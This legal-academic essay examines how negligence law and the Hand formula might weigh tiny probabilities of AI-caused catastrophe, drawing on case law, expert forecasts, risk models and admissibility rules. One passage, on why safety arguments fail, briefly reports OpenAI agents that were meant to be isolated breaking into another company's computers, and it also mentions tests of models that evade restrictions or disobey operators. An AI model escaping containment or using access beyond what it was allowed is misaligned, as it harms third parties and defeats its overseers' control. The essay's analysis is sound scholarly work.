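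In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued in a paper on climate change that a fat enough tail can make the expected loss infinite even when every possible outcome is finite. He called this the dismal theorem. In a simplified version, a disaster might halve everything people consume, or halve it twice, or three times, and so on. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer one is, and in one common version of this assumption, each halving of consumption roughly doubles the harm. If each further halving is a third as likely as the one before, it adds about two-thirds as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, every halving adds about the same amount, and the total grows without limit.

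Weitzman then argued that ignorance makes tails fat. People judge how variable the world is from a limited record, so they cannot rule out that it is much more variable than it has looked so far. Once they allow for this, the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall by less than half at each step. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has to remove the danger.

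William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. It requires both a sufficiently fat tail and a measure of welfare on which harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption cannot fall below some level above zero, or if the harm has a limit, the expected loss is finite. People with the preferences Weitzman assumed would also give up nearly all their income to avoid even a minute chance of ruin, which actual people do not do.

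Phillips-Robins agrees that extinction cannot be infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. But he objects that any ceiling on the harm is arbitrary and that the answer depends heavily on where it is set. He recommends treating the results as a sign of which direction policy should take.

Counting each living person once puts a ceiling on L in the Hand formula, so the expected loss cannot become infinite. Weitzman's argument still matters because most of the expected loss can come from a very unlikely disaster. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $1 billion, while a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of $100 billion. A court might learn something about the smaller disaster from past accidents, but it would learn very little from them about extinction, which accounts for 99% of the combined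 expected loss.

### More than one catastrophe

The Hand formula also considers each danger separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can go wrong when precautions are large enough to affect the whole economy. In one of their examples, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. While both catastrophes threaten, people would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent one of them, so each precaution is worth its cost when considered alone. After paying to prevent one, people have less to spend and face a less dismal future. They would then give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs, so the best policy is to prevent only one.

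The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) summarizes a larger example with seven catastrophes, based on rough guesses about their likelihood and cost. In this example, society would be willing to pay to prevent any one of them on its own, but it should prevent only five. It should not prevent the most damaging one, a climate catastrophe, because that is relatively unlikely.

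A single company's safeguard is too small for this to matter much. Even $1 billion is about 0.001% of the world's yearly output. But courts apply the same rule to everyone, and Martin and Pindyck note that many small projects can affect each other in the same way as a few large ones. If courts required 10,000 precautions against various remote catastrophes at $10 billion each, the total would be $100 trillion, nearly the world's yearly output, but a judge who considered each case separately would not see the problem.

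### Ways to limit the influence of tiny probabilities

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins explains why it is hard to avoid. Saving a million lives with a probability of 99.999% is better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives at very slightly lower odds is better still. Each further step looks like an improvement, but after about 1.4 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a million. Anyone who rejects that last gamble has to say which step was not an improvement.

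One response is to ignore every risk below a fixed probability. The 1990 amendments to the American Clean Air Act come close to this. They aim to bring the extra lifetime cancer risk of the person most exposed to certain emissions below one in a million. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) gives several reasons for such a threshold. Americans already face a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,160 of dying in a car accident, so they can reasonably disregard a risk of one in a million. Nobody can farm, build or travel without creating some risk of death, so a law that allowed no risk would prohibit all activity.

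A threshold designed for the most exposed person is hard to apply to extinction. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction exposes 8.2 billion people at once, which amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. A developer could also divide a risk into parts that each fall below the threshold. If a hundred updates to a model each added a risk of 1 in 10 million, every update would pass, though together they would add a risk of 1 in 100,000.

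Phillips-Robins makes a more basic objection to a probability threshold. He suggests that a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. A sensible threshold therefore has to be lower for larger harms. But setting it by weighing the probability against the size of the harm means doing the calculation that the threshold was supposed to replace.

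Some people instead set the threshold by comparison with natural risks. The probability that an asteroid will cause human extinction might be around 1 in a billion a year, and on this view a smaller artificial risk is acceptable. Kent finds this argument irrational. Everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that it hardly changed the total number of deaths.

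Bounded utility limits how bad an outcome can count as being, without changing its probability. If a court stopped counting at one billion deaths, or $13 quadrillion, the break-even probability for a $1 billion precaution would rise from 1 in 100 million to only 1 in 13 million. The court would need a much lower limit to stop tiny probabilities from deciding cases. But even with the limit at one billion deaths, a safeguard that reduced the death toll from eight billion to one billion would count as worthless, because both outcomes are at the limit. If each additional death instead counted for slightly less than the one before, the safeguard would have some value, but the last billion deaths would still count for less than the first billion.

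In *Against the Odds*, Helmreich and Pritchard (2021) propose measuring the risk of an event by how much the world would have to change for it to happen, instead of by its probability. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but a losing ticket could easily have won, since only a few numbered balls would have had to fall differently. Philosophers call this a modal account of risk, because it deals with what could happen rather than how often it does.

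Helmreich and Pritchard aim their argument mainly at large organizations whose products are sure to hurt someone eventually. In one of their examples, a bus company's brakes fail in certain rare weather conditions. The company can buy brakes that fail in half as many of these conditions, or install a warning system that detects the weather and brings the bus safely to a stop. The two options cost the same and might prevent the same number of accidents. Helmreich and Pritchard say only the warning system shows due care, because with it an accident can happen only if something goes wrong. With the better brakes, accidents remain a normal part of how the buses work.

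Low probability is therefore no excuse on this account. Helmreich and Pritchard imagine a snack that kills anyone with an undetectable gene found in one person in a million. Nothing unusual has to happen for the snack to kill, so a company that sells it is not taking due care. Under their test, a developer that released a model knowing it sometimes gave usable instructions for a biological weapon would be judged more harshly than one whose model could cause harm only if separate safeguards all failed, even if the two risks were equally small.

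Helmreich and Pritchard reply that their test is not all or nothing, because the world can be closer to an accident or further from one, and the required distance can vary with the benefits and burdens. A harder problem is that people care about being killed, and not much about how far the world had to change for it to happen. Helmreich and Pritchard accept that a safety net under a bridge makes falls less risky in their sense even if it turns out to fail as often as workers were previously hurt. Their test could therefore favor a precaution that saves fewer lives. It also gives little help where scientists disagree about how the world works. A collider disaster may be very close if strangelets can exist and consume the Earth, but it is impossible if they cannot, and physicists disagreed about which is true.

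### Remote risks in the courts

Judges have decided cases about remote risks without adopting any of these theories. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground in Manchester and hit a woman standing in the road outside her house. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the club was not negligent because the risk was extremely small. Weil quotes Lord Reid, who said that a court should consider both how remote the chance of injury is (P) and how serious the injury is likely to be (L). But Lord Reid refused to consider the difficulty of preventing the injury. In his view, if a club could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

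Under Lord Reid's rule, a defendant whose activity creates a risk above a certain threshold must remove the risk or stop the activity, whatever the cost. If the risk is below the threshold, the defendant may carry on, and the victim bears the loss. Weil sees no clear advantage in this over making the club pay for every injury, at least where the victim was not careless.

Fifteen years later, Lord Reid made cost relevant again in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966). A ship in Sydney Harbour had spilled furnace oil, which caught fire and damaged two other ships. The trial judge found that the ship's engineers would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Australia, held the ship's operator liable. Lord Reid explained that *Bolton* did not allow people to neglect every small risk. A reasonable person would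 neglect one only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The operator had no such reason, because the spill wasted oil and broke the law, and stopping it would have been easy.

The reasoning in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* comes close to the Hand formula with B, the burden of precaution, at or below zero. Under that decision, a developer that skipped a cheap test could not defend itself merely by showing that the danger was remote. It would need a reason for skipping the test. The decision gives much less guidance on expensive precautions, such as keeping a finished model off the market for a year.

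*Helling v. Carey* (1974) concerned a risk with a known frequency. Eye doctors in Washington State did not routinely test patients under forty for glaucoma, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had it. Barbara Helling, who was 32, lost much of her sight before her doctors gave her the test. The state's Supreme Court held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, although they had followed their profession's standard practice. The test was simple, cheap and harmless. If it cost $10, then testing 25,000 patients to find one case would cost $250,000, which is a reasonable price for saving someone's eyesight. This calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms. Few courts have followed *Helling* in other medical cases.

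The victims in these three cases lost, respectively, their health, their ships and their sight. All three risks were far greater than 1 in 100 million, and none of the judges had to decide whether an enormous loss could make up for a tiny probability. Lord Reid's remark about the seriousness of the consequences helps a plaintiff argue that L should count, but he did not say that it can count without limit.

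*Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) involved a potentially much larger danger, but it was not a negligence case. When licensing nuclear power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that buried nuclear waste would never leak radiation. The Commission acknowledged that this was uncertain, but the US Supreme Court let it use the assumption, saying that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Phillips-Robins observes that the Court has let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances.

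An AI company could cite the case to show that rounding down is sometimes reasonable. But the Court was reviewing the judgment of a public agency with expertise in the field and a legal duty to consider the environment. A company that decides its own product is safe has no similar claim to deference, and in a negligence suit the jury decides for itself whether the company took reasonable care.

### Rules that do without the multiplication

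The best-known alternative to cost-benefit analysis is the precautionary principle, which comes in many versions. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and one of the principle's leading critics, says its central point is to recognize the limits of human knowledge and protect against harms that nobody can yet establish. As Phillips-Robins reports, Sunstein argues that the principle cannot simply warn against new technologies, because both using and avoiding them carry risks. An AI system might destroy humanity or design cures for its worst diseases, so a rule against taking risks forbids both building the system and not building it.

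In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defended a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. It calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios, even when regulators cannot reliably estimate their probability. He gave three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody has enough information to assign a probability, in which case it can make sense to remove the worst possible outcome. The first two reasons explain why people fail to follow the Hand formula, so only the third gives a court grounds to set it aside.

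Phillips-Robins denies that there are cases in practice where no probability can be assigned. People who say they cannot put a probability on a terrorist attack still take the subway to work, so they must consider an attack unlikely. Regulators also have to choose, even if only to do nothing, and each choice implies a view of the odds. He adds that a rule of avoiding the worst case can be foolish. It would require a regulator to reject a heart drug expected to save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious danger. The rule also does not help much with a pandemic, because no available policy makes the worst case impossible.

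The subway argument shows that people act as if they had probabilities, but not that those probabilities are accurate. A defendant may fairly object to paying damages based on a number that an expert produced only because the formula required one. The heart drug is a stronger example. As with the release of an AI model, caution also leads to deaths.

Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* rejects the multiplication for moral reasons. It argues that cost-benefit analysis treats society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly accept a risk in return for a benefit to themselves, but it is different when a company gets the benefit and strangers get killed. The company can make a repairable harm fair by paying for it afterward, but when the harm is death, fairness requires precautions beforehand that the people at risk could reasonably accept. Extinction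 is the extreme case of a harm that nobody can repair.

Keating finds two stricter standards in federal statutes. A "safe level" standard, which Congress adopted for pesticide residues on food, requires people to reduce a significant risk until it is insignificant, regardless of cost. A "feasibility" standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies to dangers at work, requires people to reduce such a risk as far as they can without destroying the activity that causes it. OSHA generally considers a rule feasible if complying costs an industry less than 1% of its revenue. For a rule on electroplating, the cost was 2.7% of revenue but 65% of profits, and OSHA decided that such a strict limit could damage the industry.

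Both standards apply only to significant risks. The Supreme Court introduced this requirement in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. According to the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from gasoline vapor might well be. Keating argues that significance depends on how grave the harm is and how much the risk stands out among the other risks of the activity, as well as on its probability. An exploding fuel tank is a more significant risk in a family car than on a motorcycle, even if tanks explode more often on motorcycles, because people buy family cars to be safe. Extinction is certainly grave enough, but Keating's account leaves to judgment whether a 1-in-10-million risk of it stands out enough.

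Keating says that requiring feasible precautions is normally stricter than requiring cost-justified ones. With a loss as large as extinction, the cost-justified standard can be the stricter one. Suppose an industry sells $100 billion worth of AI services a year. OSHA's rule of thumb could require it to spend $1 billion a year on safety, but not to ruin itself. Under the Hand formula, a precaution that lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the industry's annual sales. The formula would require the precaution even if it put every company in the industry out of business.

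Keating's reason for sparing an industry is also weaker for AI. OSHA lets cotton mills expose workers to some dangerous dust because closing the mills would hurt those same workers more. The people at risk from an AI catastrophe include billions who don't work in the industry and may never use its products. If the benefits to them are not comparable to the danger, Keating's reasoning supports the safe-level standard, under which a developer could not use the cost of precautions as a defense.

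Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, two law professors, object that feasibility analysis has no sound basis in any moral theory, whether based on welfare or rights. An activity's ability to pay for a precaution has no obvious connection with how much good the precaution does. A profitable industry might have to spend heavily to prevent a few injuries, while a struggling one could go on causing many. Keating replies that efficiency is only one value among several and that safety has priority because people need it for almost anything else they want to do. That could justify demanding more than the Hand formula does, but it is less convincing as a reason to demand less merely because an industry cannot afford more. Both standards also come from statutes written for particular industries, so a court would need a reason to import them into the general law of negligence.

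Phillips-Robins would keep the multiplication but not rely on it alone. He proposes that federal agencies estimate a policy's costs and benefits in numbers, include the extreme outcomes, and never ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below some arbitrary threshold. When the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss, the agencies should also give a plausible argument for the policy in words.

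The second requirement has a statistical basis. A claim that a program will save ten lives may well be believable, but if the claim is that it will save billions, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the estimate. A careful person therefore gives less weight to a speculative estimate and more to what they already know about similar programs. In some models, this discount is so steep that the expected benefit falls as the claimed benefit rises.

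Phillips-Robins accepts that long shots are sometimes worth taking, but he thinks favorable numbers always need a robust verbal argument behind them. This approach is less definite than a formula because it takes judgment to decide how strong the argument must be. That suits a jury, which gives a verdict on all the evidence and does not have to publish a calculation. A plaintiff whose case depended on a very small ΔP would have to explain how the model could cause a catastrophe and at what point the omitted precaution would have stopped it.

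## Estimating the probability that a model causes catastrophe

A plaintiff who can explain how a model might cause a catastrophe must also give the jury some idea of how likely that was. People who discuss the danger usually quote the chance that any AI, made by anyone, will cause a catastrophe within some period. The chance that one particular model will do so is much smaller. The Hand formula instead uses ΔP, the amount by which one untaken precaution would have lowered the risk.

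As a rough illustration, suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 500 releases of frontier models contribute equally to that risk. Each release then adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. If another month of testing would have removed a tenth of one model's share, the reduction in probability (ΔP) is 1 in 100,000. At $13 million a life, losing a tenth of humanity is a loss of about $10.7 quadrillion, so the extra month of testing would be worth up to $107 billion.

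Some experts would accept the 5%, but the other inputs are invented, and a defendant could challenge all of them. Later models will probably be more dangerous than earlier ones, so the shares won't be equal. A month of testing might remove most of a model's risk or none of it. And if a competitor was about to release a model that would have caused the same catastrophe, holding one model back might make no difference.

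### Surveys and forecasts

The latest large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also questions "superforecasters", who have good records at predicting events. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The panel answered in May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

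| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2100 is eight percentage points lower when progress is slow. This gap between the rows only loosely resembles a ΔP, because no single company can choose slow progress for the whole world, and the panel did not estimate the effect of deliberately slowing down. A world in which AI happens to advance slowly may be safer for other reasons too.

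The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. These dangers may be easier for a plaintiff to prove than extinction, and they also count toward the expected loss.

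Medians hide much disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The disagreement was far wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, whose 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. A jury that heard one witness from each group would have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of about 170.

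The best-known earlier figures come from a survey of AI researchers conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of an audience at a Harvard event, whose mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%. The two questions differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arose because people worried about AI were more likely to attend. An estimate from an expert witness chosen by one side in a lawsuit is even less representative.

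The form of the question also affects the estimate, at least for people who seldom think about tiny probabilities. In an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when given as a percentage and 1 in 15 million when given as odds of "1 in X".

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks from AI, in three rounds late in 2025. Separate ratings suit a lawsuit better than a single estimate of the total risk, because a plaintiff has to allege a particular kind of harm. But the ratings are for AI in general, so they don't show how much one developer's model adds to a risk.

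Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against events, but some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the previous record.

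These two cases suggest that the panel underestimated the speed of progress, which is a reason to give more weight to the rapid row of the table. They do not discredit the panel, because events with a one-in-ten chance sometimes happen. They are weaker evidence on whether the panel underestimated the danger at a given speed.

Some people in the industry give much higher figures. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,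 has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%.

A plaintiff suing Anthropic could probably put Amodei's estimate before the jury, since the rule against hearsay does not exclude what a party's own representatives have said. The estimate would be strong evidence that the company foresaw the danger, but it would help little with ΔP because Amodei was talking about AI as a whole.

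### Tests, risk models and insurance

A developer's own tests are an obvious source of evidence about a particular model. They might measure how often the model helps with dangerous requests or tries to get around restrictions. Neither rate is a probability of catastrophe. For a weapon to kill millions, someone has to want to build it, obtain the materials, avoid the police and succeed, and the model affects only some of these steps.

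Analysts can build a quantitative risk model by estimating each step toward a catastrophe and multiplying the estimates. Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing mass death without AI, which triples to 3 in 100,000 with an AI model's help. The AI model then adds a yearly risk of 1 in 2,500. If a filter would have blocked half of that help, ΔP, the reduction in risk used in the Hand formula, is 1 in 5,000 a year. Tests can inform estimates of how much the AI model helps and how much the filter blocks. The number of groups and their chance of success without AI are matters of expert judgment, and an error in either causes a proportional error in ΔP.

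RAND, a research organization, tried to measure this kind of difference in a 2024 exercise. Teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to what they could do. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), who describe the exercise in *Dark Speculation*, wonder whether the same teams would later have chosen a deadlier weapon or found other uses for the model. Models have also improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence about a release in 2026.

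An AI developer that wrote down a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe would give a plaintiff the P for the Hand formula, so developers have a reason not to put a probability in writing. CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, had a similar reason. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), CERN stopped using numbers after the argument over the earlier collider on Long Island, and told its officials to call the probability of disaster zero, not very small. A colleague of CERN's John Ellis pointed out that critics could multiply any number above zero by the loss of the whole Earth.

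Insurance premiums reveal little about the probability of the worst outcomes, even though insurers lose money if they price a danger wrongly, because a policy limits how much the insurer pays. Suppose an insurer charges $1 million a year for a policy that pays up to $1 billion. If the insurer expects to break even, it thinks the chance of having to pay the full amount is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The price doesn't depend on whether the disaster would do $2 billion of damage or kill a billion people, since the insurer pays the same in both cases. The insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

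Insurers have experience pricing events that have never happened. An American law on terrorism insurance requires them to estimate their losses from attacks that the government invents. Carpenter and colleagues quote one such scenario, a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed, but it asked insurers to estimate only their losses (L), not the probability of the attack.

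Carpenter and colleagues propose to extend this exercise to frontier AI and to add the missing probabilities. They worry about what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future dangers only from past experience. With AI, they argue, analysts cannot yet list everything that might go wrong, let alone say how likely each event is. Their procedure has three steps:

1. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might stop it.
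2. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into a summary.

The teams then repeat the process, so that over time there are fewer dangers they haven't thought of. In the mathematical version, catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If they happen once in 1,000 years on average and cost $1 trillion each, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst who relied only on past events would put the expected loss from unprecedented catastrophes at zero.

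Carpenter and colleagues argue that the writers and underwriters should work independently. One good reason is that people who have spent weeks making a story convincing may come to find it likely. But writing out every step can also make a vague fear look much less probable.

The detail about what might stop each catastrophe is the most useful feature for a court. Underwriters could estimate the probability of the same story twice, with and without the untaken precaution. If they put it at 1 in 50,000 without the precaution and 1 in 100,000 with it, ΔP is 1 in 100,000. But the procedure is still a proposal, and it gives underwriters no data that other experts lack. Added detail can also mislead, because it makes a story less probable but often more believable.

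### Taking the numbers from the AI system

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that a court could take both P and L from an AI system's own risk assessments instead of guessing them. These assessments would be confidence scores, logged warnings and similar records that the system produces as it runs, and a plaintiff could obtain them before trial. The burden would be the cost of better safeguards, such as content filters or human oversight.

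The legal half of this argument is sound. Courts have long let plaintiffs use a manufacturer's internal studies to show what it knew, including Ford's analyses of the Pinto's fuel system. Mukherjee and Chang also cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that had no radios and so missed storm warnings. Learned Hand wrote in that case that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. Mukherjee and Chang think an AI developer that ignores its own system's warnings has a weaker defense than the tugs' owners, because the developer already has the information.

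But the records seldom contain the numbers that the Hand test needs. If a filter scores a message at 0.99 for "weapons", the score measures how well the message fits that category. It doesn't estimate the chance that anyone will be hurt, or L, the size of the loss. Suppose that 10 of a million conversations involve a real plot, and a filter catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 conversations, so the chance that a flagged conversation involves a real plot is only about 1 in 1,000. The chance that it leads to harm is lower still, because most plots would fail.

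The proposal works better for the harms that Mukherjee and Chang mainly discuss, such as car accidents, discrimination and copyright infringement, which are common enough to compare with the warnings. If a lawyer instead asked the model directly how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, its answer could reflect the human forecasts described above, which were in its training text, or its developer's influence. A model's logs can show that a company had notice of a danger, but they cannot yet replace a forecast of catastrophe.

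### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A developer may reply with a calculation that puts the risk extremely low. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. A reported risk of one in a billion is the chance of catastrophe assuming the report's argument is sound, so the reader also has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed.

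Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The bar means "given that", and ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Suppose the report's argument for a one-in-a-billion risk looks solid, and the reader gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is only 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound (0.999 × one in a billion), plus one in a million from the case where it is flawed (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). That comes to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the risk in the report. At the working figure of $100 quadrillion for L, the expected loss rises from $100 million to about $100 billion.

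A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. American weapons designers made an error of model in 1954. They understood the physics of a hydrogen bomb, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. A spacecraft bound for Mars was lost in 1999 because two pieces of its software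 used different units, which was an error of calculation. Long arguments are especially likely to contain a flaw. One safety paper on the Long Island collider had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

AI safety arguments can fail in all these ways. The theory of how large models behave is young, and a test environment may be a poor model of the outside world, as it was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into another company's computers.

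Extra uncertainty can hardly lower a stated risk of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher. The objection that it could just as well lower an estimate as raise it therefore doesn't hold for very small estimates. If the stated risk is 10%, correcting for the uncertainty makes almost no difference. The correction therefore matters a great deal for a developer's claim that a model is practically safe, but it hardly affects the forecasts in the surveys.

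Another objection is that under the correction no action would be permissible, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the correction to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong, the combined estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the original report.

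The weak point is P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the correction only doubles the original risk, from one in a billion to two in a billion. A plaintiff therefore needs some evidence that a mistake would be dangerous, not just that experts make mistakes.

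The correction does suggest a precaution. Ord and colleagues recommend independent checks, including a team assigned to attack the argument. If an outside review would catch half of all serious flaws, and the developer would fix what it found, the one-in-a-million risk would fall by half, or 1 in 2 million. At the working figure for L, such a review would be worth up to $50 billion.

### Whether a judge would admit the evidence

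A jury can weigh these figures only if the judge lets the experts testify. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has, since an amendment in December 2023, required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Judges often assess reliability by the factors in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which include whether the theory is testable, the method's error rate, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it.

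Johnson applied most of these factors to the Large Hadron Collider and concluded that they settled nothing. Only the Earth's destruction could confirm that the collider was capable of causing it, and years of safe operation would not prove that the next year would be safe. Physicists generally accepted that the collider was safe, but they were also the people running it. Johnson thought every possible witness had a stake in the answer, since physicists feared either losing their livelihoods or being killed by the collider.

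The factors are more useful to a court in an AI case. Experts can test whether a model gives usable instructions for a weapon, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it disobeys its operators, but they cannot test the whole path to extinction. Forecasters have error rates for questions that have already been resolved, such as the one about the Millennium Prize Problems, but not for catastrophes. The error rates that Ord and colleagues borrow from medicine may be quite different from those of a developer's safety team.

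Much research on AI risk appears online without peer review by a journal. Johnson argues that open criticism online can serve the same purpose of exposing mistakes. *Daubert* did not require publication in a journal.

General acceptance is also less one-sided than it was for the collider. AI researchers disagree in public about the danger, and many, including people at the leading companies, think it is substantial. The field broadly accepts that the question is serious but hasn't settled on a number. Some experts may be biased, because employees of AI companies often own shares in them and some critics have built careers on warning about AI. Judges usually leave it to lawyers to bring out this kind of bias in cross-examination.

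The biggest obstacle to admitting an expert's estimate is probably the gap between the data and the conclusion. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when that gap is too great. A witness who used a survey about AI this century to estimate the risk from one model, and then the effect of one more month of testing, would be making two large inferences. A judge might well exclude the resulting number but let the witness describe the model's tested abilities and explain how a safeguard would have worked. The judge might still admit the surveys as evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

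Rule 702 applies to the defendant's experts too. If a developer wanted its expert to testify that the risk was one in a billion, it would have to show that the expert used a reliable method to reach that figure, which may be difficult.

### Judging the institution instead of the science

Johnson argued that judges considering the collider should ask how likely it is that the people who judged the project safe made a mistake, instead of trying to settle the science themselves. Courts are used to questions about human behavior, and they can order an organization to hand over its documents and order its staff to testify.

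Johnson says a judge should look for four problems. The underlying theory might be too new or unstable. The work might contain errors in its data, calculations or assumptions. Honest people might have deceived themselves through groupthink or loyalty to a project they had spent their careers on. Ambition and self-interest might have influenced the result.

He drew many of his examples from the collider's history. In 1999, physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the new collider might. In 2003, CERN argued that any black holes would evaporate, but a respected physicist questioned the theory of evaporation the next year. CERN then turned to new arguments based on the survival of certain stars. All five members of the group that wrote its 2008 safety report worked in CERN's own theory division. Ellis, one of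 the five, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion".

Johnson later suggested checking what experts say in defense of a project against what they say elsewhere. One physicist wrote that nobody knows how gravity works at very small scales, yet said that the collider posed "precisely zero risk". A lawyer could make the same comparison if an AI executive warned the public about extinction and then told a jury that the danger was far-fetched. Johnson also suggests trusting short arguments more than long ones, because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias.

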